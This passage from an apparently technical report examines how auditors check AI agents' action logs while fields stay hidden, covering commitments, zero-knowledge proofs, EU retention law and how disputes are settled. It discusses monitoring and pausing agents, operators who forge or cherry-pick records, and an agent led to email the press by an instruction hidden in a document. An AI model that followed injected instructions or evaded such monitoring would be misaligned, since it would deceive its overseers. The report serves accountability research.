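| Encrypted content | Empty | No |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets the same hashes as before, because none of them depended on the encrypted content. The gateway also marks the row as erased and adds an entry about the erasure to the chain, so an auditor can tell that the content once existed.

After the erasure, the auditor can still confirm that the gateway allowed the call. If the client supplies a copy of what was sent, the auditor can compare its hash with the one in the row. Without a copy, the auditor can't answer any question that depends on the content, so a firm should allow for late complaints when it sets the retention period.

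The erasure may also be incomplete. Kodathala mentions no salt in the content hash, so someone might be able to use the hash to guess a short message such as "approve 4,150.00" after the firm has deleted it. A salted commitment would fix this if the gateway deleted the salt along with the content. The gateway also records reasons for its decisions, such as the path of a forbidden file, which may contain a client's name. And because the gateway encrypts everything under one master key, anyone with that key could read deleted content that survives in a backup.

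As with any hash chain, detecting a complete rewrite requires a checkpoint. Kodathala reports that all 58 of the software's tests pass, including tests of erasure, but doesn't report the overhead of erasure separately.

### Redactable signatures

A *redactable signature* lets someone remove chosen fields without the signing key, and the original signature remains valid for the rest. Suppose the mail gateway signs all 16 fields on 6 March. In June, the firm removes the amount and gives the auditor the other 15. The auditor can confirm that the gateway signed these fields, and the gateway doesn't have to take part.

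The simplest way to build one is to sign a list of salted commitments, one for each field, and replace each removed field with its commitment. For an auditor, this is much the same as SD-JWT, and it adds one 32-byte hash for each removed field.

More elaborate schemes add other features, not all of them useful in an audit. Some let the signer mark fields that nobody may remove, which a gateway could use to ensure that every auditor sees the recipient and the time. Others hide the fact that a field has been removed. That would be a serious defect in an audit, because the auditor needs to know what is missing in order to ask for it. BBS signatures let the holder produce a fresh proof for each reader, so that readers can't match two disclosures by comparing signatures. This protects a person who shows the same identity card in many places, but an auditor usually wants to match disclosures, and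 a correlation identifier such as "tx-23" would link them even with fresh proofs.

All these schemes assume that the signer recorded the fields truthfully. They also apply to one signed record at a time, so they can't show whether the firm has withheld other records. The more elaborate schemes use mathematical operations that are slower than hashing. Farley, Ghosh, Bindschaedler and colleagues, and Kodathala all use hashes with either ordinary signatures or keyed hashes, so their measurements don't show how these schemes would perform on an agent's records.

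### Zero-knowledge proofs

Sometimes an auditor needs to know something about a hidden value but not the value itself. For example, a firm might forbid its agent to send a settlement offer above 10,000 without a partner's approval. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the firm can convince the auditor that an offer was within the limit without revealing the amount.

For the email record, the proof would show that the firm knows an amount, a salt and four sibling hashes that together produce the signed root, and that the amount is below 10,000. The auditor runs a program that checks the proof against the root, and sees none of the hidden values.

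The proof has to be tied to one particular record. Otherwise, a firm that proved the recipient of its 4 March email was on an approved list could reuse that proof for its 6 March email. Farley's draft therefore requires the proof to include the root of the receipt's fields among the values the auditor checks.

The auditor also has to trust several things besides the firm's original record:

- The proof system must be sound, so that nobody can produce a convincing proof of a false statement.
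- Some systems begin with a setup that creates secret values. Anyone who kept those values could forge proofs.
- The program must express the rule correctly. If it tests the wrong field or the wrong limit, the proof will be valid but useless.

These proofs work for rules that a program can test, such as whether a value is within a limit or on a list. They would not help with a rule that an email must not disclose anything that could identify the client.

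Producing a proof usually takes much more computing than checking it. Many systems turn every step of the calculation into simple equations, and SHA-256 needs tens of thousands of them for each short block of data. Checking the email's amount would involve at least five hashes. Farley's draft specifies the link to the receipt but gives no timings, and Bindschaedler and colleagues leave zero-knowledge proofs to future work. Neither shows whether it would be practical for a firm to produce proofs for every action an agent takes.

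More simply, the signer can record a less precise value. Farley's spending receipt shows only whether an agent has used less than 25% of its budget, 25% to 75%, more than 75%, or more than the whole budget. This hides the budget without difficult mathematics, but the auditor has to trust the signer's calculation.

Repeated answers can also reveal a hidden value. If the auditor may ask whether the amount is below 5,000, then below 2,500 and so on, about 20 answers are enough to identify one of a million possible amounts. The firm and the auditor should therefore agree on the questions before the firm produces any proofs.

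A proof can cover a set of records as well as a single field. For instance, it could show that every event under an epoch's root complied with a rule, which would stop the firm from choosing only favourable events. The same-records lemma still applies to anything outside that set.

### The methods compared

The last column of the table is about records that exist but that the firm withholds. None of the methods can detect an action that nobody recorded.

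| Method | What the auditor can check | Cost | What still leaks | Does it expose a withheld record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salted commitment | One opened field | One hash and one salt per field | That the field exists, and its name if the record shows it | No |
| Farley's tree of fields | Chosen fields of one receipt | Four hashes per field revealed out of 16 | Position, approximate number of fields, links through the root | Only gaps in the middle of a chain, unless an outsider holds the count and last hash |
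| SD-JWT, by Fett and colleagues | Chosen fields of one token | One hash for every field that may be hidden | Approximate number of fields, links through the signature | No |
| Ghosh's PCM | All arguments of a chosen call | 4.2–6.1 KB per message with one claim; about 1 ms to verify | Tool names, times, approvers, log size | No; a proposed extension would expose gaps after the event in question |
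| Bindschaedler and colleagues' event keys | The whole content of a chosen event | 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, possibly without encryption | Tool names, times, probably sizes; the epoch key reveals every event in the epoch | Yes, within an epoch, if the auditor receives all its event records |
| Kodathala's erasure | That a decision existed, and whether a surviving copy matches | Not measured separately | Decisions, content hashes, possibly names in recorded reasons | Yes for gaps; an outside copy of the latest hash is necessary to detect a rewrite or missing final rows |
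| Redactable signature | The fields that remain after removal | One hash per removed field in the simplest form; no measurement for agent records | Often the number of removed fields; links in the simplest form | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether a hidden value meets a stated rule | No measurement for agent records | The answer, and the value itself after enough questions | Only within a committed set that the proof covers in full |

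## How to decide which fields an auditor sees

Salted commitments and similar methods let a firm reveal almost any field and hide the others, but they do not determine which fields an auditor should see. It is better to begin with the question the auditor has to answer than to hide every sensitive field. A firm that hid every sensitive field would hide the recipient of the email to the press, because an address can be personal data, and the auditor might then be unable to tell whether the email left the firm.

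### Working back from the question

The auditor can write down the question, list the fields on which the answer depends, and look for a less revealing substitute for each. For the March emails, the list might look like this:

| Question | Fields the answer depends on | Verdict without them | Less revealing substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the email go to an address outside the firm? | Recipient | Undecidable | The recipient's domain, the part of the address after the @ |
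| Did a grant cover the email? | Recipient and attachment hash, in both the gateway's log and the grant log | Undecidable, unless one of the two is enough to rule out every grant | A code that is the same in both logs whenever the recipient is the same |
| Did the approval come before the delivery? | Both times | Undecidable | The order of the two events, if an independent record establishes it |
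| Could this person approve the email? | Approver | Undecidable | The approver's role on that day |
| Did the email reveal the client's settlement offer? | Message and attachment | Undecidable | The finding of an independent reader |

An auditor can answer the first question from the domain alone, because the firm's rule distinguishes between organisations, not people. The second question depends on who the recipient is, because permission to email one journalist does not cover a colleague at the same newspaper.

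Changing a field slightly can matter as much as hiding it. The logs record the approval of the 4 March email four seconds before its delivery. If the firm rounded both times to the minute to avoid exposing its staff's working patterns, the auditor would see 10:02 twice and could not tell from the times which came first. Salting can cause a similar problem. If the gateway and the authorization server salt the recipient separately, the same address produces two different values, and the auditor cannot match them until the firm opens both.

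The fields an auditor needs also depend on what the earlier fields show. Policy P-7 requires a grant that names both the recipient and the attachment's hash. Suppose the auditor can see the recipient's domain and the hash of the file sent to the press, but not the recipient's full address. If the complete grant log contains no grant with that hash, the email violated P-7 no matter who received it. The auditor needs the address only if such a grant exists, so it makes sense to ask for the hash first.

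### Sorting fields into tiers

A firm must make many of these choices before any audit begins, because its policy checker needs some of the fields as soon as the agent tries to act. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* describes a way to make these choices field by field. Its authors built the system and run it only in a small number of private pilots.

In this system, a program called the client runs alongside the agent in the customer's own environment. When the agent wants to act, the client sends information about the action to a policy engine. The engine's decision goes into a signed, hash-chained log called the ledger. The client limits what reaches the engine and the ledger by sorting each field into one of three tiers:

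| Tier | Which fields belong in it | What the client sends | Example from an email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Those a rule may need and that identify nobody | The value itself | Size of the message: 2,048 bytes |
| Derived | Those a rule may need but that identify a person or record | A projection | "Jane.Doe@Customer.COM" becomes "customer.com" |
| Payload | Those no rule needs | Nothing | The subject line, "patient 778812 discharge summary" |

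A *projection* is a less revealing value that the client computes from the field. The paper lists five: a recipient's domain, whether a payee is on the firm's approved list, the name of an outside service, the general form of a web request, and the folder that holds a file. Its worked example uses another, replacing a list of attachment hashes with the number of attachments.

If the firm sorted whole actions instead of individual fields, it would have to class all emails the same way. Classing them as sensitive would prevent it from enforcing a rule about outside recipients, and classing them as harmless would put their subject lines in the ledger.

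The paper applied the tiers to 19 fields from five types of action. Eleven cross to the policy engine as they are, six cross only as projections, and two, an email's subject line and a payment's memo, do not cross at all. So 8 of the 19 fields, or 42%, never cross in raw form. The fields and rules come from the paper's reference set, so another firm might find a very different split.

The client drops any field that nobody has classified or whose projection it does not recognise. A recipient without an @ sign produces an empty domain, which matches nothing on a list of domains. This is safe if the rule lists permitted domains, but a rule that lists forbidden domains would not stop the email.

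Refusing actions by default doesn't protect the fields. If an administrator moves the subject line from the payload tier to the policy tier, the client starts sending every subject line, and no refused action alerts anyone. Customers can therefore set a limit, inside their own environment, on what the client may ever send. The limit is off by default, and the paper has no evidence about how many customers would turn it on.

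### A digest taken before minimisation

Before the client drops or projects anything, it writes all the parameters in a standard format and computes one hash:

digest = SHA-256(all parameters)

The ledger stores this digest. Suppose the firm withholds subject lines from the policy engine in March and begins sending them in June. The March entries stay valid because their digests always covered the subject line, and an auditor can check entries from both months in the same way. If the client had hashed only the fields it sent, the auditor would need the disclosure rules for each date to interpret the hash. Taking the digest before withholding fields also made it possible to add minimisation to a ledger that already contained entries.

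However, the June change does not reveal the March subject lines. To check an old entry, the auditor needs a character-for-character copy of the full parameters from another source. An auditor who wants to confirm only the recipient therefore has to see the subject line too. With a tree of salted fields, the firm could reveal the recipient alone.

The digest covers only what the client receives. In the paper's email example, the client receives the subject line, recipient, message size and attachment hashes, but not the message text. An auditor could therefore use the digest to confirm which files the agent attached, but not what it wrote.

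### What the projections still reveal

*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* examines how much each projection gives away:

| Projection | Example of what crosses | What a reader can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's domain | customer.com | The recipient's organisation and, over time, whom the firm writes to |
| Payee on approved list | Yes or no | Only whether the payee is on the list |
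| Outside service | The name of a specialist medical service | Sometimes the most sensitive fact, such as a kind of illness |
| Form of a web request | /v1/patients/{id}/records | The purpose of the request, and any username in the path |
| Folder | /data/patients/{id}/ | That the file belongs to a patient |

An early version of the folder projection leaked the identifier it was supposed to remove. It replaced only the parts of a path that looked like identifiers, such as plain numbers, so it left the sample file name "patient-record-778812" unchanged because the number was joined to words. A test caught the leak by searching the client's entire output for the identifier. The sample came from the paper's own code, and the paper reports no leak of a real patient's record.

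The paper's method now removes the last part of every path without trying to clean it, so a firm can no longer write a rule that applies only to spreadsheets in a certain folder. As described, the method would still let through the same identifier, or a client's name, if it were used as a folder name.

### Guessing the parameters from the digest

The paper's leakage analysis covers the projections but not the digest. The digest formula has no salt, so anyone who can guess every parameter can confirm the guess by hashing it. The paper presents this check as a benefit because it lets an auditor test a candidate set of parameters.

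Suppose a hospital's agent sends an email without attachments. The policy engine receives the recipient's domain and the size of the message, which leaves the full address and the subject line to guess. If the domain has 500 likely addresses and every subject line follows the pattern "patient 778812 discharge summary", with only the six-digit number changing, there are 500 million combinations. At a million hashes a second, a laptop could try them all in a little over eight minutes and reveal both the patient's number and the recipient. The ledger also records the exact size of the parameters in bytes, which would rule out many guesses before any hashing.

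Attachments make guessing much harder because the parameters include a hash of each file, which someone without the file cannot practically guess. The attachment in effect acts as a salt, but it gives no protection against an employee who has the file, or against anyone if the file is a standard form that can be downloaded.

The client could add a secret salt before computing the digest, and the firm could still change its disclosure rules without affecting old entries. But a salt would also give the firm control over who can check the digest. A person who has all the parameters can check them against an unsalted digest without the firm's help, but a salted digest also requires the salt, and a firm under audit may be slow to provide it. A third party could hold copies of the salts to prevent this.

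### Trust in the client

The policy engine never receives the full parameters, so it can't check the digest or the projections. A dishonest client could submit the digest and domain for an email to the firm's own lawyer, let the agent send the document to the press instead, and still get a valid ledger entry.

*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* accepts this risk as tolerable for several reasons. The client has to prove its identity before it can submit a digest. The customer can keep its own copies of the parameters and recompute the hashes. The ledger is mainly meant to expose later changes, including changes by the company that runs it, and a false digest does not affect that protection. The paper also argues that a customer who forged a digest would be forging evidence about its own conduct. This argument is weak in an audit, because the audited firm has a reason to forge evidence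 that it complied.

The server records which definition of the action applied, including the tier of each field, and rejects any client request that includes a definition. The client also sends a hash of the tier rules it used, so the server can record any mismatch with its own rules. One of the two client versions does not yet send this hash.

The paper suggests that a zero-knowledge proof could show that the projections match the digest, but does not build one, partly because it might slow down every decision. Even with such a proof, the client could describe one email while the agent sent another. To detect this, an auditor would also need the gateway's log, to compare its recipient and attachment hashes with the parameters behind the digest.

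### What each reader needs

The separate views that Shi and DiFranzo want for different readers are one way to divide the fields. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Compliance*, propose levels of disclosure for records of financial compliance checks. They are executives of ChainIT, the company whose system they describe. The last column applies both proposals to the email to the press:

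| Reader | Shi and DiFranzo | Blackburn and colleagues | Fields in the email case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal investigator | Detailed steps and errors, as for a developer | Sources, matches, reviews and overrides, according to role | Full address, message, attachment and blocked attempts, but no passwords |
| Outside auditor | Versions of the policy, model and harness; extent of permissions; overrides | An authorised package of evidence | Domain, attachment hash, grants, times, policy version and the number of emails in scope |
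| Regulator | No separate view | The same package, within the regulator's legal powers | The auditor's fields, and the message if the law allows |
| Affected person | The action that involved them, its claimed basis and how to get a remedy | A minimal outcome, such as "pending review" | What left the firm, when, to whom, on what authority, and whom to contact |

Blackburn and colleagues group auditors with regulators, but the two have different powers. An outside auditor hired by the firm usually sees what the contract allows, while a regulator may be able to demand records by law. An auditor's contract should therefore specify which fields the firm must provide and what happens if it refuses.

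The proposals differ most on what to tell the affected person. Shi and DiFranzo want that person to learn the reason for the action, whereas under Blackburn and colleagues' scheme a customer might learn only that a payment cannot proceed. This restriction has a legal basis in finance, because banks in the United States must keep suspicious activity reports confidential and an explanation could reveal that one exists. Avoiding such a disclosure is a poor reason to tell the client in the email case so little, because the client already knows that the document leaked. Where the law forbids an explanation, someone with fuller access has to check the decision on the affected person's behalf.

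Restricted access also limits what a reader can verify. Blackburn and colleagues note that a signed decision can show who made it, under which policy and from which evidence, but a reader who cannot open the source cannot confirm that the source was right. They also want the system to record every access and export. They list as open questions which data each kind of reader may receive and which parts of the system are in use, in pilot or only proposed.

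### How true records can mislead

An operator can give a false impression without altering anything. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a short summary can hide the point at which the decisive action happened, and that the system that acted may also write the explanation of what it did. An operator can do the same with genuine, signed records by choosing which ones to show:

- It can show the grant for the 4 March email beside the delivery of the 6 March email. If it hides the recipient and attachment in both, the auditor may assume that they match.
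- It can show an approved email but leave out the earlier attempt that a policy check blocked.
- It can reveal only a domain that belongs to a public email provider. If the client uses that provider, the auditor may assume the email went to the client when it went to a journalist's private account.
- It can hand over only the emails that complied.

Suppose the agent sent 100 emails in scope and three of them broke the policy. The firm hands over 40 genuine records, all compliant, as a sample. If the auditor had drawn 40 at random, they would have had a (60 × 59 × 58) / (100 × 99 × 98), or about 21%, chance of missing all three violations. When the firm chooses the records, it can leave out all three every time. Even a random sample can't support a claim about every email, but it gives the auditor a good chance of disproving a false one.

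The auditor should therefore choose the records. The firm can first list every email in scope by identifier, without its contents, and the auditor can compare the count with the gateway's. The firm should then reveal the same fields for every email the auditor selects, include all its attempts and approvals, and list each withheld field with a reason. If the firm reveals recipients for some emails and hides them for others, the auditor should ask why.

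An auditor can also learn from when disclosure rules changed. The field-tier ledger records the definition that applied to each action, so an auditor could see that an administrator had moved a field to the payload tier the day before a disputed email. The change might be innocent, but the auditor would know to ask about it.

### Retention and erasure in EU law

What an auditor can see also depends on what the firm has kept. Article 26 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. They must do so for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data". Article 19, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically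 Generated Logs* reproduces, sets a similar minimum for providers of these systems. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), the July amendment that postponed the high-risk duties, left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged. But it lets the European Commission limit some duties for AI systems covered by product-safety laws, if those laws give equal or better protection. These duties include logging under Article 12 and the provider's retention duty under Article 19, but not the user organisation's duty under Article 26.

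By contrast, Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a firm to process only the personal data necessary for its purpose and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. The July amendment restates that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from special provisions such as those for detecting bias.

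The AI Act requires firms to keep logs for at least six months unless data-protection law provides otherwise. The GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where a firm needs the data to meet a legal obligation or handle a legal claim. Neither law has rules for applying these exceptions to a particular field in an agent's log. A cautious reading is that the firm must keep the log for six months but needs a reason for each item of personal data in it. Since Article 12 of the AI Act prescribes specific fields only for remote biometric identification, most firms can avoid part of the conflict by not logging unnecessary details.

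The retention duty covers only high-risk systems. The GDPR applies much more widely, so many agents will have a legal limit on how much personal data their logs contain but no minimum retention period under the AI Act. An auditor depends most on logs from separate systems, such as a mail gateway or an authorization server, but the duty probably doesn't cover these because it concerns logs that the AI system generates.

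An append-only log makes erasure harder. A firm can delete its own copy of an email's parameters, but the unsalted digest stays in the ledger, and someone might still recover the recipient from it by guessing. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) describes a draft protocol for recording work that people and agents do together. The paper suggests keeping only hashes and references in the log and storing sensitive files elsewhere, but it leaves selective disclosure, redaction and the right to erasure to future work.

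A single retention period is unlikely to suit every action. Shi and DiFranzo suggest setting periods by type of action and preserving selected records once a dispute begins. For example, a firm might keep the details of an internal calendar change for a month, but keep the details of an email sent outside the firm for a year in case a complaint comes late.

### Fuller access or less

The argument for showing auditors more fields is that nobody can be sure beforehand which ones will matter. If the agent emailed the press because of an instruction hidden in a document, the auditor could establish the violation from the recipient and the grant log, but would need the document and the agent's earlier steps to find the cause. Shi and DiFranzo cite Ezell and colleagues, who call for activity logs, system documentation, access to the system and information about its tools after an incident. Withholding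 fields also tends to favour the firm under audit, since a hidden field can change the verdict from violation to undecidable.

One reason to restrict what an auditor sees is to protect the people in the records. The client, the journalist and the firm's employees did not all agree to an audit, and nobody can make an auditor forget what a message said. The message could also leak from the auditor's copy. Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Chappidi and colleagues showing that record-keeping for accountability can increase surveillance at work and provoke resistance. Only 9 of the 63 documents they reviewed clearly dealt with privacy or surveillance. They add that a user may not understand even a complete log, and that the log may never reach anyone with the power to order a remedy, so the amount of evidence should depend on who will use it and for what.

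Withholding fields is easier to justify when the audit question is narrow than when the auditor is looking for the cause of a violation or the harm it did. An auditor can check P-7 with a handful of fields, and disclosing the text of every message would expose clients without improving the verdict. The firm and the auditor can start with the fields the question requires and agree which findings will give access to more. A grant that names the attachment might entitle the auditor to see the full recipient, and a confirmed violation might entitle an independent reader to see the message. They should agree on these conditions before the audit, because a firm that has seen what the evidence suggests has a reason to resist further disclosure.

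## How a challenge to the record is handled

Even after the parties agree on which fields an auditor sees, they may dispute what the records show. The client may suspect that a hidden field would change the result, or Alvarez may deny having given the approval in the log. A *challenge* is a formal objection to a record, to its completeness or to a conclusion drawn from it. The parties should first establish what the challenger disputes, because that determines which record could resolve the objection and who holds that record.

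### Five kinds of challenge

| Challenge | Who might raise it | Record that would answer it | Who must produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action never happened | A client who never received a promised email, or an operator whom someone blames for one | A receipt signed by the recipient's service, or the gateway's complete log | Whoever runs that service or gateway |
| Nobody approved the action | The client, or the person whose account gave the approval | A grant that names the recipient and attachment, or a complete grant log without one | The team that runs the authorization server |
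| Someone changed the record | Anyone with an earlier copy or a checkpoint | The current log, and the earlier copy or checkpoint | The operator for the log, the outsider for the copy |
| Something is missing from the record | The client, a regulator or the auditor | A second writer's complete log for the same period | The second writer |
| A withheld field would alter the verdict | Anyone who received the record with fields hidden | The opening of that field | Whoever holds the value and its salt, usually the operator |

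A record that answers one of these challenges may not answer another. For example, the gateway's entry shows that the email left the firm, but not that the press received it. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes a system that accepts a claim of receipt only if the receiver signed a record of it. The system keeps a bundle of evidence for each message between two organisations' agents, so that a reviewer can check the evidence later without access to either organisation's systems. In a small test that Alshammari and Bahsi designed themselves, the checking program rejected all 17 defective cases.

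Signed evidence of approval may not settle a dispute. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which handles purchases by agents, uses signed mandates for the customer's intent and the cart, and requires the merchant to sign the checkout. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that these signatures do not show that the cart matched what the person asked for. A customer who wanted a refundable ticket and got a non-refundable one would also need a record of the original request to prove the mismatch.

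Rules about who may complain can exclude the person harmed. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which the company that provides an agent promises that it will follow certain rules and deposits money to back the promises. Only the registered user of a session can claim the money. In the email case that user would be Alvarez, so the client whose document leaked could not claim it.

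### From the complaint to the verdict

Suppose the client complains about the email to the press. The firm responds with the grant for the 4 March email, but hides the recipient and the attachment in both the grant and the delivery record. The client suspects that the firm has selected what to show in a misleading way, and objects that the hidden fields would change the verdict.

The firm should immediately suspend routine deletion of the agent, gateway and grant logs for the disputed period. It also needs to keep the hidden values, their salts and the version of the policy in force. Alshammari and Bahsi add the history of the signing keys, including when each key was valid and whether anyone revoked it. Without that history, an auditor may not be able to tell whether a key that the firm retired in May was valid in March.

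Under the July amendment to the EU AI Act, published on EUR-Lex, the European Commission's AI Office can order an operator to retain all the data the office needs to assess compliance. This power covers only the systems the office supervises, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying model and those that are part of very large online platforms or search engines.

The parties then write down the disputed claim, in this case that grant g-5531 covered the email delivered on 6 March. Otherwise the firm could answer an easier question, such as whether a person had approved some email that week. The claim also determines which openings the auditor requests. Here the auditor requests those for the recipient and the attachment hash in each record, and has no reason to ask for the message or the subject line.

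The auditor checks the four openings against the commitments in the signed records and finds that the attachment hashes differ, so the grant does not cover this email. The auditor then searches the authorization server's complete log for another grant that does, finds none, and reports a violation of P-7.

The verdict should state the claim, the policy version, the records and openings the auditor used, and any field that remained hidden. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes a useful test for a decision record. A reader with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the result, see how far it extends, work through it again and challenge it. A program alone can't apply this test. In Brandes's experiments, a format check accepted a record whose claim, rule, limits and route of challenge were all empty.

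Brandes takes the idea partly from how courts review public bodies. An American court judges an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones. A similar rule would suit the firm. If it relied on the click in the chat window in March, it could explain the click more fully in June, but it could not rely on an approval written in June. It could still use a genuine March grant that it had overlooked, because that evidence already existed.

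EU law treats an inadequate statement of reasons as a defect even when the decision was right. A reviewer could likewise send back an audit verdict because it doesn't identify its evidence, without deciding whether the verdict was correct. The reviewer should be someone who did not reach the original verdict, and should have the same records and openings.

### An automated version

Hua and colleagues automated much of this procedure. The user files a claim with a bond, a sum that goes to the provider if the claim fails. The provider sends the full session log to an independent verifier, which checks it against hashes published earlier and applies the promised rule.

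The researchers filed 16 claims about an agent that wrote files. The verifier rejected six claims about permitted writes and upheld eight about forbidden writes or altered logs. The other two concerned a forbidden write that the provider had deleted before publishing any hash. The verifier rejected the claim when the user had no evidence and upheld it when the user supplied a signed checkpoint from the session. A user who may want to challenge a log therefore needs a checkpoint before any dispute begins.

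These scripted claims show that the procedure works, but not how it would handle a real disagreement. The rules also can settle only some complaints. They detected a violation in 63.6% of 709 benchmark runs that contained one. The detection rate rose to 79.8% when the researchers changed some of the harnesses to record more, including the user's approval of each exact call.

The rules also flagged about 7% of the 298 runs that had no violation. In one of these, the user asked the agent to email hotel details to the user's wife and gave her address only in the conversation, which the rule could not check. A provider wrongly flagged in this way would need a way to appeal, but the published procedure does not include one.

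### When the challenger cannot see the field

Suppose the client wants to know whether the message to the press mentioned the settlement offer, but the message also discusses another client. The firm can open the message to a neutral examiner instead of the client. The examiner checks the opening against the commitment in the signed record, reads the message and answers only the agreed question, such as whether it states the amount of the offer. The client can compare the commitment cited in the examiner's report with the one in the client's own copy of the record to confirm that both refer to the same message.

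The client still has to trust the examiner's answer, so both sides should help choose the examiner and agree in advance on the question, the fee and the date for deleting any copies. The client should be able to submit arguments before the examiner answers, because it is hard to rebut evidence without seeing it. If the answer requires judgment, for example about whether a passage identifies the client, a second examiner can review it.

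A neutral examiner may still see too much. In Hua and colleagues' system, the verifier receives the whole log even if the user disputes a single action. Hua and colleagues suggest that a zero-knowledge proof could replace the verifier, but they have not built one. Opening only the disputed fields would be a simpler way to limit what the verifier sees.

EU law has a comparable arrangement for companies under investigation. The July amendment lets a company inspect the AI Office's file on terms that protect business secrets, and the office sets the terms if the parties can't agree. The office may still disclose information it needs to prove an infringement.

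### When the record is silent

A neutral examiner can't help if no record contains the answer. For tx-31, the email whose grant log the firm lost, the auditor can stop at "undecidable", but someone still has to decide whether the person affected gets a remedy. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that when evidence is insufficient, courts still decide the case by applying a *burden of proof*, which determines who loses if a fact remains unproven. Generally, each party has to prove its own claims, although the details vary by country and area of law.

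If that rule applied to tx-31, the challenger would have to prove that no grant existed, using a log that only the firm could have kept. This is the best argument for putting the burden of proof on the operator. The operator chooses the fields, decides how long to keep the logs, and can prevent most gaps at the lowest cost. If the challenger bore the burden, the operator would also benefit from losing an incriminating log.

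Under Article 72 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive, if a customer denies authorising a payment, the provider must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately. The provider's own record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. The dispute over Alvarez's click is similar, since the firm's main evidence of approval is an entry its own software wrote.

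Hua and colleagues go further by having the verifier rule for the user, as if it had found a violation, if the provider does not supply a matching log within three days. This gives providers a reason to keep good records, but it also penalises those that lose records by accident. The researchers' software holds new records in memory until it can store them, so a crash can destroy a record for which the user already has a checkpoint. The provider would then lose the claim even if the agent had done nothing wrong.

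Requiring payment when a log is not produced has other drawbacks. People could bring weak claims about periods for which they knew the log was gone, and operators would have a reason to record everything, including personal data they don't need. The user also wouldn't learn what happened from a payment, and Hua and colleagues accept that it does not prove a violation. The provider pays the same amount whether or not there was a violation, so a provider worried about what the log would reveal could withhold it and pay.

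*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, allowing automatic settlement only on evidence that the outside service signed or that others can independently replay. Claims based on the operator's own evidence go to review. The scheme also does not cover public disclosure, so it would not compensate the client for the email to the press.

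Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty. A sensible compromise is to decide this by why the information is missing. If the firm had promised to keep the grant log, or the law required it to, the firm should bear the consequences of losing it. If the firm deleted the log on a published schedule before anyone complained, the challenger should have to offer other evidence. In both cases the auditor's verdict should remain "undecidable", because deciding who bears the uncertainty does not establish what the agent did.

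### Questioning the agent while it works

Disputes might be easier to resolve if the records included an explanation from the time of the action. In *Verifiability-First Agents*, Gupta (2025) proposes challenging the agent during its work, a step called challenge-response attestation. Monitoring programs compare the agent's signed receipts with a file that sets out what it may do. If an action looks suspicious, the system prompts the agent to explain why it chose that action and how it fits the task, then keeps a signed copy of the answer and checks it against the receipts. A separate controller can pause the agent or block its tools.

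Gupta tested the complete system in 150 episodes and also measured the effect of removing each part. The complete system detected violations in 11.9 seconds on average. Without the challenge step, detection took 7.1 seconds longer, and the share of episodes that could be perfectly reconstructed from the receipts fell from 85% to 75%.

These results are difficult to interpret. A challenge begins only after a monitor has flagged an action, so it is unclear why removing the challenge step would delay detection. Some of the figures also conflict. The system detected violations 12.4% faster than ordinary log monitoring according to the paper's text, but 45% faster based on the times in its table. The false alarm rate is below 7% in the text and 9% in the table. Gupta doesn't report how many challenges the system issued or how many of the agents' explanations were true.

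Other parts of the design are only proposals. They include zero-knowledge proofs, a version of the challenge step for long tasks, and a way for organisations to share signed evidence without exchanging raw logs.

Even a reliable version would be of limited use in the email case. The agent's signed answer would show how it explained the email, but not that the explanation was correct. If detection took 11.9 seconds, the email would probably have been sent before the challenge began.

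### Random spot checks

An auditor can also look for bad records before anyone complains, by checking a random sample. If a share *p* of the records is bad and the auditor makes *n* independent checks, the chance of finding at least one bad record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*:

| Bad records | Checks | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 − 0.99^300, about 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 300 | 1 − 0.9999^300, about 3% |
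| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 − 0.9999^30,000, about 95% |

The formula assumes that a check always detects a bad record. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, Claude flagged only about half of the altered records. If 1 in 100 records were bad and each check had a 50% chance of missing a bad one, 300 checks would have a 1 − 0.995^300, or about 78%, chance of finding at least one. The auditor should draw the sample from the gateway's list of emails, not from the harness's log.

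Spot checks are a poor way to settle a dispute over a single effect. If the agent sent 10,000 emails and the client disputes one, a random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. Even if all 300 records are good, up to about 1% of all the records, or 100, could still be bad, including the disputed one. The auditor has to examine the record of the disputed email. A sample with several bad records would still give the auditor a reason not to rely on the firm's log without a second record.

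### The right to an explanation

People can challenge an action only if they know enough about it. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives some of them a right to an explanation from the organisation that used the AI system. This right applies when the organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

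According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide on agentliability-eu.pages.dev, the right to an explanation does not cover safety components of critical infrastructure such as water supply and road traffic. The guide also notes that Article 86 covers decisions in which a person took part, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions that are solely automated. A job applicant a firm rejected based on an agent's score could therefore ask for an explanation. The client in the email case probably could not, because Annex III does not list sending documents as a high-risk use.

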